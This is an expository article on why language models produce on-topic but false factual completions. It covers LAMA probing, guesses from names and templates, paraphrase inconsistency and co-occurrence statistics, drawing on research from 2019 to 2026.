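# Surface heuristics in language models and the on-topic but false completions they produce

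## Factual completions and what counts as knowing a fact

A language model estimates how likely each word is to appear at a given place in a text. Its completion is the word or words it produces to continue a text or fill a gap in one. Given "The capital of Canada is", a model will usually produce "Ottawa", which is true. When a model gets a sentence like this wrong, it tends to name another place, often one connected to Canada. One explanation is that the model responds to superficial features of the prompt, such as the look of a name, the phrasing of the question or how often two words appear together, rather than retrieving the fact. Researchers first developed this explanation on small models, and work from 2025 and 2026 examines the same question in much larger ones. Judging this explanation requires an account of how a model arrives at a completion and what it would mean for a model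 to have stored a fact.

### From text to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Chang and Bergen (2024) describe the steps in *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of more than 250 studies. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000 to 250,000. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of usually 10 to 100 layers. Each layer mixes information between positions, so the vector at "is" comes to also reflect "capital" and "Canada". The model then uses the final vector to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. "Ottawa" might receive 0.8, "Toronto" 0.05 and "banana" almost zero.

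Language models differ in the context they use to predict a word. The GPT models predict each word from the words before it. The probability of a sentence is then the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, such as the probability of "Ottawa" after "The capital of Canada is". BERT, which Google released in 2018, is trained to predict randomly chosen hidden words from the text on both sides. In "The capital of Canada is ___, a city in Ontario", BERT can use "a city in Ontario" to fill the gap, while a GPT model can use only the words before it.

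In both cases training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of whichever word the text actually contains. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word, and nothing else enters into it. If a character in a novel announces that the capital of Canada is Toronto, training on the novel pushes "Toronto" up exactly as an encyclopedia pushes up "Ottawa". True completions gain their advantage only because people write them more often. (Developers usually add later training stages, some of which do reward correct answers.)

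Cleaner text would not remove the errors altogether. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by comparing generation with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones. Any language model can be used as a classifier by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. They test this classifier on an even mix of valid training statements and randomly chosen errors. The rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus two corrections that are small when false statements far outnumber true ones and the model is well calibrated. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from this first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem sets a minimum error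 rate but does not determine which wrong answer appears. It also has little bearing on Ottawa, which training text mentions constantly.

### Triples, cloze prompts and LAMA

To test factual completions in bulk, researchers need facts in a uniform format, usually a triple of subject, relation and object. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025), a study of how factual knowledge develops during training, gives the example (Canada, has_capital, Ottawa). A cloze prompt is the same fact written as a sentence with the object missing.

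Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, made this the standard method with a test they named LAMA, for LAnguage Model Analysis. They drew their facts from four sources:

- Google-RE, a set of facts from Wikipedia, for places of birth, dates of birth and places of death
- T-REx, a collection of triples matched to Wikipedia text, for 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts each
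- ConceptNet, a database of common-sense statements such as "Ravens can fly"
- SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, for 305 questions, which they rewrote by hand as fill-in sentences

"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" uses one template for each relation in Google-RE and T-REx, such as "[S] was born in [O]". It keeps only single-token objects and has every model rank the same set of about 21,000 words. A model scores a point when the correct object ranks first. If a question has several correct answers, the paper removes the others from the ranking before scoring. It defines knowledge in terms of this test, so a model knows a fact if it can predict the masked object in a sentence that expresses the fact.

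The larger version of BERT scored 32.3% on T-REx, where always giving a relation's most frequent answer would score 22.0%. Its T-REx score was 74.5% on relations that pair each subject with one object and each object with one subject, such as "capital of". It fell to 34.2% on relations where many subjects share an object, and to 24.3% where both subjects and objects can have several partners. The model scored only 10.5% on Google-RE.

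"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" drew attention by comparing BERT with a conventional system for extracting facts from text. That system received the sentences that stated the facts, along with generous help in matching names to entities, and scored 33.8% on T-REx and 7.6% on Google-RE. BERT did about as well with only the prompt and no additional training, so its answers had to come from its parameters. The paper therefore suggested that a language model might serve as a knowledge base that people query in ordinary language.

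Even if an answer comes from a model's parameters, the parameters may not hold the triple. Petroni and colleagues themselves warned that BERT could have picked up associations between subjects and objects from their co-occurrence. They also described their scores as a lower bound on what the models know, since a better template might elicit more. Templates do miss some facts, but correct guesses raise the score, so it is a lower bound only if correct answers are not guesses.

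Versions of LAMA's format are still used to test newer models. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) uses BEAR, a descendant of LAMA that writes out a full sentence for each candidate answer and compares the sentences' probabilities, so the same test works for both masked and next-word models. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) defines knowing a fact in nearly the same way, requiring the model to give the true sentence a higher probability than versions with a wrong object.

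### Four kinds of answer

Completions of "The capital of Canada is" can fail in quite different ways.

| Completion | Right type of answer | Related to Canada | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | yes | yes | yes |
| Toronto | yes | yes | no |
| Nairobi | yes | no | no |
| banana | no | no | no |

LAMA's main score gives the last three completions zero, but they differ as evidence of what affected the answer. "Nairobi" suggests that the word "capital" had an effect and "Canada" did not. "Toronto", the largest city in Canada and the capital of Ontario, suggests that both words had some effect, but did not lead the model to Canada's capital. "Toronto" is an on-topic false completion, meaning an untrue answer that is of the right type and related to the subject.

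Petroni and colleagues observed that BERT's wrong answers were generally of the correct type, and their published examples include several on-topic but false completions. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT ranked Rome just above the correct answer, Florence. For the developer of JDK, Oracle's programming toolkit, it gave IBM, then Intel, then Microsoft.

How often a test turns up each kind depends partly on its design. A model may continue the Canadian sentence with "located" or "one", which are valid continuations but not answers. To avoid this, *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) restricts the candidates to words that are a correct object somewhere in the same relation. This rule excludes "banana", so the model deserves no credit for avoiding it.

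### What recall requires

Suppose a model completes "Barack Obama was born in" with "Hawaii". Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, point out that a model might produce "Hawaii" whenever the prompt contains "Barack Obama", regardless of the other words. Its answer about his birthplace would count as correct on the LAMA benchmark, but the same model would also give Hawaii as the place where he went to law school.

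Here, a model recalls a fact when its answer depends on both the subject and the relation because it has stored that particular fact. We can test this by changing the prompt. If the model recalls Canada's capital, its answer should change from Ottawa to Nairobi when "Kenya" replaces "Canada", and to Toronto when "largest city" replaces "capital". The answer should stay at Ottawa when only the wording changes, as in "Canada's capital city is".

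Heinzerling and Inui built an experiment around these requirements. They trained RoBERTa, a BERT-type model, on 100,000 statements of where people were born and 100,000 of where people died. Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and died in Princeton, so associating his name with a single city could not produce both answers. The model learned 98% of the statements, so it had learned to use the relation as well as the subject. Yet when they tested birthplaces in other words, accuracy fell to 32% for questions such as "Where was Barack Obama born?" and to 20% for "S is from O". The second drop is partly reasonable, since people are not always from where they were born, but the first is harder to justify. Further training on between 5 and 500 examples of a new wording recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the model had stored something more general than a string of words, but it could not reliably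 apply it to a new wording without that training.

Models trained on ordinary text showed the same weakness. Elazar and colleagues wrote 328 templates for 38 relations to express each fact in several ways. BERT-large gave the right object for 48.1% of facts with LAMA's original template and for 29.5% with every template. They also report a baseline that always gives the most common object for a relation. It is perfectly consistent across wordings but right only 23.1% of the time. Paraphrase therefore cannot be the only test, since this baseline's errors appear only when the subject changes.

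Two studies of newer models appear to disagree about whether phrasing matters. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, put reworded questions to 13 models. GPT-4.1, the strongest on factual questions, correctly answered 38.3% of a set of hard ones in their original wording, and its average over all wordings was almost identical. But for 29.7% of the questions, the verdict on its answer (correct, incorrect or not attempted) varied with the wording. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, also tested 13 models, including GPT-5, and found no significant effect of phrasing.

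The two results are compatible. Calderon and colleagues compared the overall distribution of scores under two phrasings, where gains on some facts can offset losses on others, as Faghih and colleagues saw in their averages. Calderon and colleagues also sampled eight answers to each question, whereas Faghih and colleagues took one answer per wording, which flips easily when two candidates are nearly tied. Rewording therefore seems to have little effect on a strong model's average score but to decide the outcome for a fair number of individual questions.

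A stricter standard is possible. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compare the LAMA definition with philosophical accounts of knowledge, and object that it requires a correct answer in only one wording and ignores whatever follows from the fact. In their example, Llama-3-8B affirmed that platypuses are mammals and that platypuses lay eggs, but denied that mammals lay eggs. On one of the accounts they discuss, the model therefore does not know that platypuses are mammals. Recall as defined above is less demanding because it concerns where a single answer comes from, and a model can store one fact while contradicting it elsewhere. Like two of the accounts they review, though, this definition does not count a lucky guess as knowledge.

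### Heuristics, ignorance and hallucination

A surface cue is a feature of the prompt's words that correlates with an answer without stating the fact asked for. A heuristic is a rule that turns such a cue into an answer. A model follows a heuristic when its answers vary as they would if it applied the rule, whether or not the rule exists anywhere in the model as an instruction. For example, a model asked for a country's capital might follow the rule "name the city that texts mention most often with this country", which would correctly give Paris for France but would plausibly give Toronto for Canada, whose capital is Ottawa.

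This differs from ignorance, where the fact is absent from the model's parameters. A model that lacks the fact might fall back on the rule and answer Toronto, or it might decline to answer. A model that has stored the fact might still answer Toronto if the cue outweighs it. So we can't tell from the wrong answer alone whether the model lacked the fact.

Calderon and colleagues tried to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it has stored but can't recall, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the article's text up to the answer, either alone or followed by a question. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it, two asking for the object and two, in the reverse direction, asking for the subject. By this measure GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts,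 yet without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. Some of the shortfall comes from reverse questions, such as "Which country has Ottawa as its capital?", which go beyond what recall requires here. GPT-5 did worse on these (74%) than on direct questions (82.9%). The stored share may also be slightly too high, since a long passage can help a model infer an answer, although the researchers screened out facts that looked guessable. Even so, for the strongest models, missing facts explain only a small part of the errors on this test. Heuristics could explain some of the rest, but the test doesn't show that they do.

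On-topic false completions also belong to a wider class of errors called hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues use that word for any plausible falsehood, which would cover Toronto along with an invented dissertation title or a fictitious birthday. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines it as output that is inconsistent with the training data or with the text the user supplied. This definition only partly overlaps with the category of on-topic false completions. Asked after the Paris Games of 2024, a model whose training text ends in September 2023 may say that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. That is an on-topic false completion but not a hallucination in the *HalluLens* sense, because it is consistent with the model's training data. Conversely, a model that describes a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore at length is hallucinating, but its answer is not an on-topic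 false completion because there is no true object for it to displace.

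## Guessing from names and from the wording of the question

A prompt can hint at its answer. Someone who has never heard of the singer Tommy Nilsson may still guess that he speaks Swedish, and someone who sees only the words "was born in" can often be right by naming a large city. A model that guesses this way gets credit on LAMA for facts it may never have stored. Several research groups have tried to measure how much of a model's score comes from guessing.

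### Names that suggest the answer

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) introduces the problem with an imaginary quiz. A contestant claims to know a lot of facts and correctly says that the actor Jean Marais spoke French. The questioner is impressed, but then remembers that Jean is a typical French name and asks about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. The contestant says "Italian". The contestant has scored 50%, but probably guessed the first answer from the name too.

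The smaller version of BERT did much the same. It correctly completed "The native language of Jean Marais is" with "French". For four other French-speaking actors, it gave Italian (Daniel Ceccaldi), Albanian (Orane Demazis), Spanish (Sylvia Lopez) and English (Annick Alane). All four wrong answers are languages, and the Italian and Spanish ones match how the actors' surnames look.

To see how much such guesses raise BERT's score, Poerner and colleagues removed the LAMA questions in which the name could help. Their string match filter deletes a question if the correct answer appears inside the subject's name, as "Apple" does in "Apple Watch". It removes 12% of all questions, but 81% of those about manufacturers ("Fiat Multipla is produced by ___") and 75% of those about what something, such as Christmas Island, is named after.

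"Jean Marais" doesn't contain the word "French", so a question about him passes the string match filter. The person name filter catches it by checking what BERT associates with the name. It splits the name in two and has BERT complete "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", then does the same with "Marais". If "French" is among the top three answers for either part, the filter deletes the question. For questions about places, BERT fills in a city or country instead. Poerner and colleagues applied this filter to questions about nationality, language, and places of birth and death. It removed 58% of the questions about native languages.

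They named the remaining questions LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names". The table gives the percentage of questions for which the model's first answer was correct, averaged over relations.

| Model | Original LAMA | After string match filter | After both filters (LAMA-UHN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.2 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| BERT-large | 30.6 | 24.6 | 23.0 |
| E-BERT-replace (base size) | 29.1 | 29.2 | 28.2 |

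BERT-base lost nine points, almost a third of its score. E-BERT-replace provides a check on whether the remaining questions are simply harder. It is BERT-base with a vector for the person or thing in place of its name, so it can hardly ever use the spelling of a name. Its score barely changed, which suggests that these questions are not much harder in general.

The results vary more for single relations. On "named after", BERT-base fell from 61.6% to 5.0%, so nearly all its success there came from copying part of the name. On native languages it fell from 72.2% to 45.8%, while E-BERT-replace fell only from 85.8% to 81.9%. The effect of names is less clear on the Google-RE birthplace questions because both models dropped, BERT-base from 14.9% to 5.9% and E-BERT-replace from 16.2% to 9.4%. The person name filter probably removes many people born in famous cities, whose birthplaces are easier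 for any model to predict, so BERT's drop on these questions overstates the effect of names.

BERT may well have stored the fact that Marais spoke French. The filter removes the question because a correct answer can't show whether BERT recalled that fact or guessed it from his name. The nine points therefore represent correct answers that names could explain, some of which BERT may have recalled.

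### When guessing from a name is sensible

One objection is that nothing is wrong with these guesses. If a model has never seen a statement of Tommy Nilsson's native language, his name is the best evidence it has, and "Swedish" is a much better answer than a random language. Training encourages this guess, because if 90% of the people with such names in the training text speak Swedish, the model minimizes its average penalty by giving "Swedish" a probability of 0.9. Poerner and colleagues themselves point out that the best guess from a name tends to be correct. LAMA also doesn't let a model decline to answer.

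We think the objection is right about a model that lacks the fact, if the name carries some information. BERT apparently got very little from the name "Orane Demazis", and its guess of "Albanian" was worse than a more widely spoken language would have been. But even a sensible guess is not recall, and someone who uses a model as a knowledge base, as Petroni and colleagues suggested, wants to know Daniel Ceccaldi's own language, not the usual language of people with similar surnames. The errors also fall mostly on people whose names suggest a country other than their own.

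BERT had probably seen the relevant information during training. The vectors in E-BERT-replace come from the text and links of Wikipedia, which was also part of BERT's training data. With these vectors, the model answered 81.9% of the native-language questions in LAMA-UHN, compared with 45.8% for BERT with ordinary names, so Wikipedia contained enough information to answer most of the questions. BERT may still have failed to store that information, in which case guessing would be reasonable.

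The objection fails if the model has stored the fact but misses it because of the name in the question. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They built RedirectQA, a set of 14,672 facts covering 16 relations, using Wikipedia redirects, which send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article "The New York Times". Each fact comes with the title of the subject's article and at least one other name for the subject, so the name can change while the relation and the correct answer stay the same.

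Some of the answers from Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, show what can happen:

| Name in the question | Asked for | Answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Guetta | occupation | DJ | yes |
| Jack Back (a pseudonym of Guetta) | occupation | actor | no |
| José García Castro | sport | baseball | no |
| Pepillo II (another name for Castro) | sport | soccer | yes |
| Stan Coveleski | occupation | baseball player | yes |
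| Stan Covaleski (a misspelling) | occupation | actor | no |

Pythia seems to have learned Guetta's occupation, so missing information about his work doesn't explain why it calls his alias, Jack Back, an actor. It gives the same wrong answer for the baseball player whose name is misspelled. "Actor" may be its default when a question about an occupation contains an unfamiliar name, though two examples aren't enough to establish that.

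In a pilot study on an older set of questions, Nishida and colleagues tested Pythia-12B on 14,489 pairs of names. The model was right under one name and wrong under the other in 23.7% of pairs. Their counts imply that it answered 7,106 questions correctly with the article's title but missed about 40% of those with the other name. In 608 pairs it was right only with the other name. Some of the correct answers may have been guesses from a helpful name, and changing the name would remove the hint, so a flip does not always mean that the model had stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. The name affected the answer either way, but only flips that involve a stored fact count against the objection.

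In the main experiment, all 13 models changed some answers when the name changed. The models ranged from Pythia with 410 million parameters to Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-4o-mini, so none is among the strongest models of 2026. Changes in accents, punctuation or capital letters had the least effect. Pseudonyms, former names and abbreviations had the most, and initialisms such as "NYT" were especially hard. Misspellings and other common errors generally fell in between. Larger models were often more consistent than smaller ones from the same family.

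Nishida and colleagues tested whether models learn a separate set of facts for each name. For ten of the models, they counted how often each name appeared in the training text and how often the person or thing appeared under any name. They then calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely one count is related to accuracy when the other is held fixed. For questions that used the article's title, Pythia-12B's accuracy had a partial correlation of 0.148 with the total count and −0.009 with the count for the title. Text about David Guetta under other names thus seems to help with questions that call him David Guetta. The correlations are small, so frequency leaves most of the variation in accuracy unexplained, but they suggest that the models partly connect different names for the same subject.

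The defence of guessing holds for facts a model has not stored. RedirectQA gives good reason to think that when a name is unfamiliar, models also fail to recall facts they have stored, but it doesn't measure how often they then guess from the look of the name.

### Answers that the wording favours

LAMA-UHN leaves out questions whose answers can be guessed from a name, but a model can still guess from the rest of the sentence. A template such as "[S] was born in [O]" makes some cities more likely than others regardless of the subject, a preference called template bias.

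Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, measured the effect of a question's wording by blanking out the subject as well as the object. They gave BERT-large the template "___ was born in ___" and recorded the probability it assigned to each word in the second gap. With no subject, these probabilities show which answers BERT ranks highest from the template alone. The researchers then compared them with BERT's answers to the full questions.

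LAMA is poorly suited to this comparison because its correct answers are heavily skewed. On average, the five most common answers to a relation cover 48% of its questions, so even a model that had stored every fact would give a few answers repeatedly. Cao and colleagues therefore built a second test, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations but an equal number of facts for every answer within a relation. They drew the facts at random from Wikidata, a large public database of triples.

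| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covered by the five most common correct answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Questions covered by BERT's five most common answers | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| BERT's answers that were correct | 30.4% | 16.5% |

BERT concentrated on a few answers almost as much when the correct answers were spread evenly. In more than half of the relations, its answers on the two tests had a correlation above 0.8. Its answers on WIKI-UNI also had a correlation above 0.6 with the probabilities without a subject, again in more than half of the relations. RoBERTa-large showed the same pattern, and its accuracy fell from 23.7% to 13.6%. Cao and colleagues call this "guided guessing", in which the template supplies a set of likely answers and the subject moderately influences the choice.

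Their claim that the template "dominates" the predictions is harder to accept. The correlations compare how often BERT gives each answer across a whole relation, and they don't tell us whether it ignored the subject in a particular question. A model that ignored the subject completely would give the same answer to every question with the same template. On WIKI-UNI it could score at most about 1.7%, because that is the average share of the most common correct answer. BERT scored almost ten times as much, so the subject often made a difference. Some of the drop from LAMA to WIKI-UNI may also come from less familiar facts, since LAMA's facts come from triples matched to Wikipedia sentences and those in WIKI-UNI are a random sample from a database. (*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* relies on correlations, while *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*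 (2022) estimates causal effects of the training data.)

Template bias also changes how we should interpret improvements in prompting. Petroni and colleagues had thought better templates were possible, and later researchers found some that raised BERT's score from 30.4% to about 40%, either by searching text for phrases or by using a program to search for word sequences. Cao and colleagues found that the better sets of templates also favoured answers whose distribution was closer to that of LAMA's correct answers. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

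Some of the successful templates hardly express the relation. For citizenship, changing "x is y citizen" to "x returned to y" raised accuracy from 0% to 43.6%. For the place where someone worked, "x used to work in y" scored 11.0%, while "x was born in y" scored 40.3%. People often work where they were born, but a sentence about birth can't show that BERT has stored where someone worked. The original citizenship template is also bad English, so part of that improvement may come from more natural wording. A higher score is therefore not reliable evidence of better recall, although some rewordings surely do help a model recall a fact.

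Similarly, adding solved examples to a prompt mostly helped BERT produce the right type of answer, such as a city, and did little to help it choose the right city. When Cao and colleagues placed ten other facts of the same relation before each question, BERT's accuracy rose from 30.4% to 36.2%. But when they ranked the correct answer only against other words of the same type, the examples improved its rank in 33% of cases, left it unchanged in 35% and lowered it in 31%.

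### Longer answers and less familiar facts

LAMA's single-token answers are common words. For places, they are mostly countries and large cities, which a model is also likely to guess. *KAMEL* (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022) has a wider range of answers and covers 234 relations, with 200 test questions for each. Its answers can be numbers or names of any length, and they average almost five tokens. A question can have up to ten correct answers, and the test accepts alternative labels such as "USA" for the United States of America.

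Kalo and Fichtel took their facts from Wikipedia because the models' training data probably included it. They also removed most questions whose answer appears in the subject's name, much as the string match filter does. They tested five models that predict the next word, and gave each one up to ten solved examples to show the format.

When a question has several correct answers, a simple percentage correct no longer works as a score. Suppose the test lists five languages for Natalie Portman and the model names four, three of which are on the list. Its precision is 75% because three of its four answers are correct, and its recall is 60% because it found three of the five listed languages. (Recall here doesn't mean remembering a fact.) The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, which is high only if both are high.

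The largest model, OPT-13b, scored an F1 of 52.9% on LAMA and 17.6% on KAMEL. On the 40 relations that the tests share, it scored 24.0% with KAMEL's questions, so KAMEL's additional relations explain only a small part of the gap. Always giving the most frequent answer for each relation would score 9.7% on KAMEL, more than half of OPT-13b's 17.6%.

Scores on individual relations vary widely around that average. OPT-13b scored 93% on animal breeds, but most of the animals are racehorses and nearly all of those are Thoroughbreds. It scored 91.6% on continents, where the answer to many of the questions is Antarctica. It scored 0% on dates of birth. Every model gave a plausible four-digit year, but OPT-13b's answers were off by 59 years on average. It also scored 0% on which places border each other, where most of the questions concern small municipalities.

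KAMEL differs from LAMA in several ways, so guessing alone can't explain its lower scores. Its answers are longer, which makes them harder to produce exactly, and many of its subjects are obscure. KAMEL also keeps questions about people whose names suggest the answer. OPT-13b did much better than its average on native language (62.8%) and citizenship (46.4%), two of the relations most affected by Poerner and colleagues' person name filter. Guesses from names could explain some of this, but so could the small number of languages and countries to choose from.

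### Sentence patterns and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

A question's grammar alone might also act as a cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked whether models link a sentence's pattern of parts of speech with a subject area. "Where is Paris located?" follows the pattern adverb, verb, name, verb. They report that a model still answered "France" when given "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same pattern.

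To test this under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 sentences built from T-REx triples. They gave each relation its own grammatical pattern and kept the wording neutral. For example, the pattern for the country relation was "[S] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [O]". They then changed the words, or used the pattern of a relation from another subject area. The table shows the share of correct answers for the 13-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions.

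| Wording | Example for countries | Relation's own pattern | Another relation's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | "generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | "broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | "specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 13% | 24% |
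| Paraphrase with new grammar | "One would be correct to state that…" | 84% | 50% |

The large drops in the last column show that the sentence's form affected the answer, but the neutral wording never stated which relation the question was about, so the model had little else to infer it from. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model completed Catalonia's country sentence with "Spain". Given "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding", the form used for a different relation, it answered "province". Shaib and colleagues counted this as an error, although nothing in the sentence asks for a country. The experiment shows that models can learn to infer a relation from a sentence's form. It is weaker evidence that form overrides a clearly stated relation.

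The antonym result is also less striking than it looks. In the example above, lacking a detachment means much the same as having a connection, so the sentence keeps most of its meaning.

Random words give the clearest test of grammar alone, because only the pattern of parts of speech remains. Accuracy fell to between 13% and 24% across the three model sizes, and the correct pattern gave no advantage over a different one. These results do not match Zewe's account in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, MIT's news article on the study, which reports that the models often gave the correct answer even when the question was complete nonsense.

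Shaib and colleagues also tested models they had not fine-tuned, mainly on tasks such as judging whether a tweet is positive or negative. They sorted the templates for each input by whether the model had answered correctly with the original wording, then replaced words with synonyms. GPT-4o was right 69% of the time with templates that had worked and 36% with those that had failed. For GPT-4o-mini the figures were 100% and 44%, while Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% with both. Some gap is expected, since a template that failed on an input will probably fail again after a small change. The researchers call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative, because they could not confirm that these models had trained on the templates. They did not test reasoning models.

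These tests support only the claim that familiar phrasing can steer a model's answer. They don't show how much grammar contributes to false answers about facts, and they don't explain the answer to the nonsense question about Paris. A model could answer "France" without using the grammar, because "Paris" and "France" often appear together in text.

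## Co-occurrence of subject and answer

In English Wikipedia and a collection of books, 31,535 sentences mention both Paris and France, and 3,042 mention both Paris and Germany. A model could therefore name the right country for Paris by choosing the country that appears most often with Paris, without having stored anything about capitals or borders.

### Three measures of association

The co-occurrence count of two terms is the number of texts in which both appear. Researchers count sentences, documents or stretches of fixed length, and the choice matters because a long document can mention a person and a city that have nothing to do with each other. Dividing the count by the number of texts that mention the subject gives the conditional probability of the object given the subject, written P(object | subject). Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares this with how common the object is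 in general:

PMI(subject, object) = log₂ [P(object | subject) / P(object)]

PMI is positive if the object is more common in texts about the subject than elsewhere, negative if it is less common, and zero if it is equally common. Some papers leave out the logarithm, which does not change the ranking.

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical example in which Canada shares 246 documents with Toronto, 19 with Ottawa and 8 with London. To calculate the other measures, suppose also that 1,000 of a total of 100,000 documents mention Canada.

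| City | Documents with the city | Documents with the city and Canada | Conditional probability | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 2,000 | 246 | 0.246 | 3.6 |
| Ottawa | 100 | 19 | 0.019 | 4.2 |
| London | 4,000 | 8 | 0.008 | −2.3 |

For Toronto, the conditional probability is 246/1,000, or 0.246. The city appears in 2% of all documents, so its PMI is log₂(0.246/0.02), or about 3.6. A model that followed the count would answer "Toronto", but one that followed PMI would answer "Ottawa", because Ottawa is rare overall and its 19 appearances with Canada therefore give it a higher PMI. The claim that a model relies on co-occurrence is thus ambiguous, since different measures can favour different answers.

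### How many facts counting gets right

Kang and Choi tested four models, from GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters to GPT-J with 6 billion. The research group EleutherAI had trained all four on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte text collection, so Kang and Choi could count the documents in it that mention both a LAMA subject and each possible answer. They gave LAMA's T-REx questions to the models and also answered the questions with three simple rules. The first rule picks the most common word overall, the second picks the word that shares the most documents with the subject, and the third picks the word with the highest PMI.

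When answers were limited to the correct objects from the same relation, choosing the word that shared the most documents with the subject answered about 60% of the questions correctly. GPT-J did no better.

However, the list of candidates and the names of some subjects make the rule more accurate. Every candidate for "Bell Labs is owned by" is the owner of something, so the list already supplies much of the meaning of "owned by". Some subjects' names also contain the answer. For example, every document that mentions the Apple Watch also mentions Apple.

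An equal score also doesn't show that GPT-J answers by anything like counting. *Counting Clues* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared a counting rule's answers with a model's on each of 719 medical exam questions that ask for the most likely of five diagnoses. GPT-4o first picked out five features of each case, such as "double vision". The rule then chose the diagnosis that best fitted those features, based on how often each feature appears within 1,000 tokens of the diagnosis in Dolma, the open training text of the OLMo models.

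The rule scored 46.7% and OLMo-7B scored 44.1%, but they mostly succeeded on different questions. Both were right on 24.8%, not far above the 20.6% that Jia and colleagues would expect if the two sets of correct answers were unrelated. Their errors overlapped somewhat more. When both were wrong, the published figures imply that they chose the same wrong diagnosis about 40% of the time, compared with 25% if they had chosen at random among the four wrong options. Some of that agreement probably arises because some wrong diagnoses fit a case better than others.

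### Wrong answers that appear more often than the right one

Errors are better evidence than scores that a model relies on co-occurrence, because a stored fact and a high co-occurrence count often lead to the same correct answer. Kang and Choi give several errors by GPT-J, with the number of Pile documents in which each answer appears with the subject.

| Prompt | Correct answer | GPT-J's answer |
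|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs is owned by | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |
| La Promesse was created in | Belgium (87) | France (3,420) |
| Yutaka Abe died in | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |
| Tim Mitchell was born in | Detroit (19) | London (246) |

These look like what the counting rule predicts, although "Tim Mitchell" is a common name, so some of the 246 documents may be about other people. Kang and Choi found that in 38% of GPT-J's errors, the word it gave had a higher count than the correct answer. In the other 62%, the correct answer had at least as high a count, so a preference for the more frequent word can't explain those errors.

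Kang and Choi also grouped the errors by how often the correct answer appears in documents about the subject, and concluded that the bias is worse for rare facts. Some of their groups are below.

| Share of the subject's documents that contain the correct answer | Errors in which the wrong answer had a higher count | Average share that contain the correct answer | Average share that contain the wrong answer |
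|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 100% | 42% |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 42% | 37% | 37% |
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 70% | 9% | 29% |
| 1/64 to 1/32 | 85% | 2% | 26% |
| Below 1/64 | 95% | 1% | 26% |

The rise from 0% to 95% is partly a result of how the figure is calculated. If the correct answer appears in every document about the subject, no other word can have a higher count, so the figure must be 0%. If it appears in only 1% of them, almost any familiar word of the right type will have a higher count, and even a model that guessed at random among well-known places would seem strongly biased. The last two columns support this explanation, since the wrong answers become only moderately less frequent while the correct answers almost disappear. A fairer test would compare GPT-J's errors with wrong answers drawn at random from the same relation.

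The 26% in the bottom row may still be meaningful, because it is high for words with no particular connection to the subject. But countries and large cities appear in many documents regardless of the subject, so GPT-J could also have been choosing common words.

Word frequency alone does not seem to decide what newer models answer when they have a free choice. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), which covers 105 models, the favourite answer was also the most frequent in text of the answers given in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is more frequent in text than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of 828 answers for vegetables. This comparison does not show how co-occurrence affects factual questions, because the census questions have no single correct answer and the frequency of each word was counted by itself.

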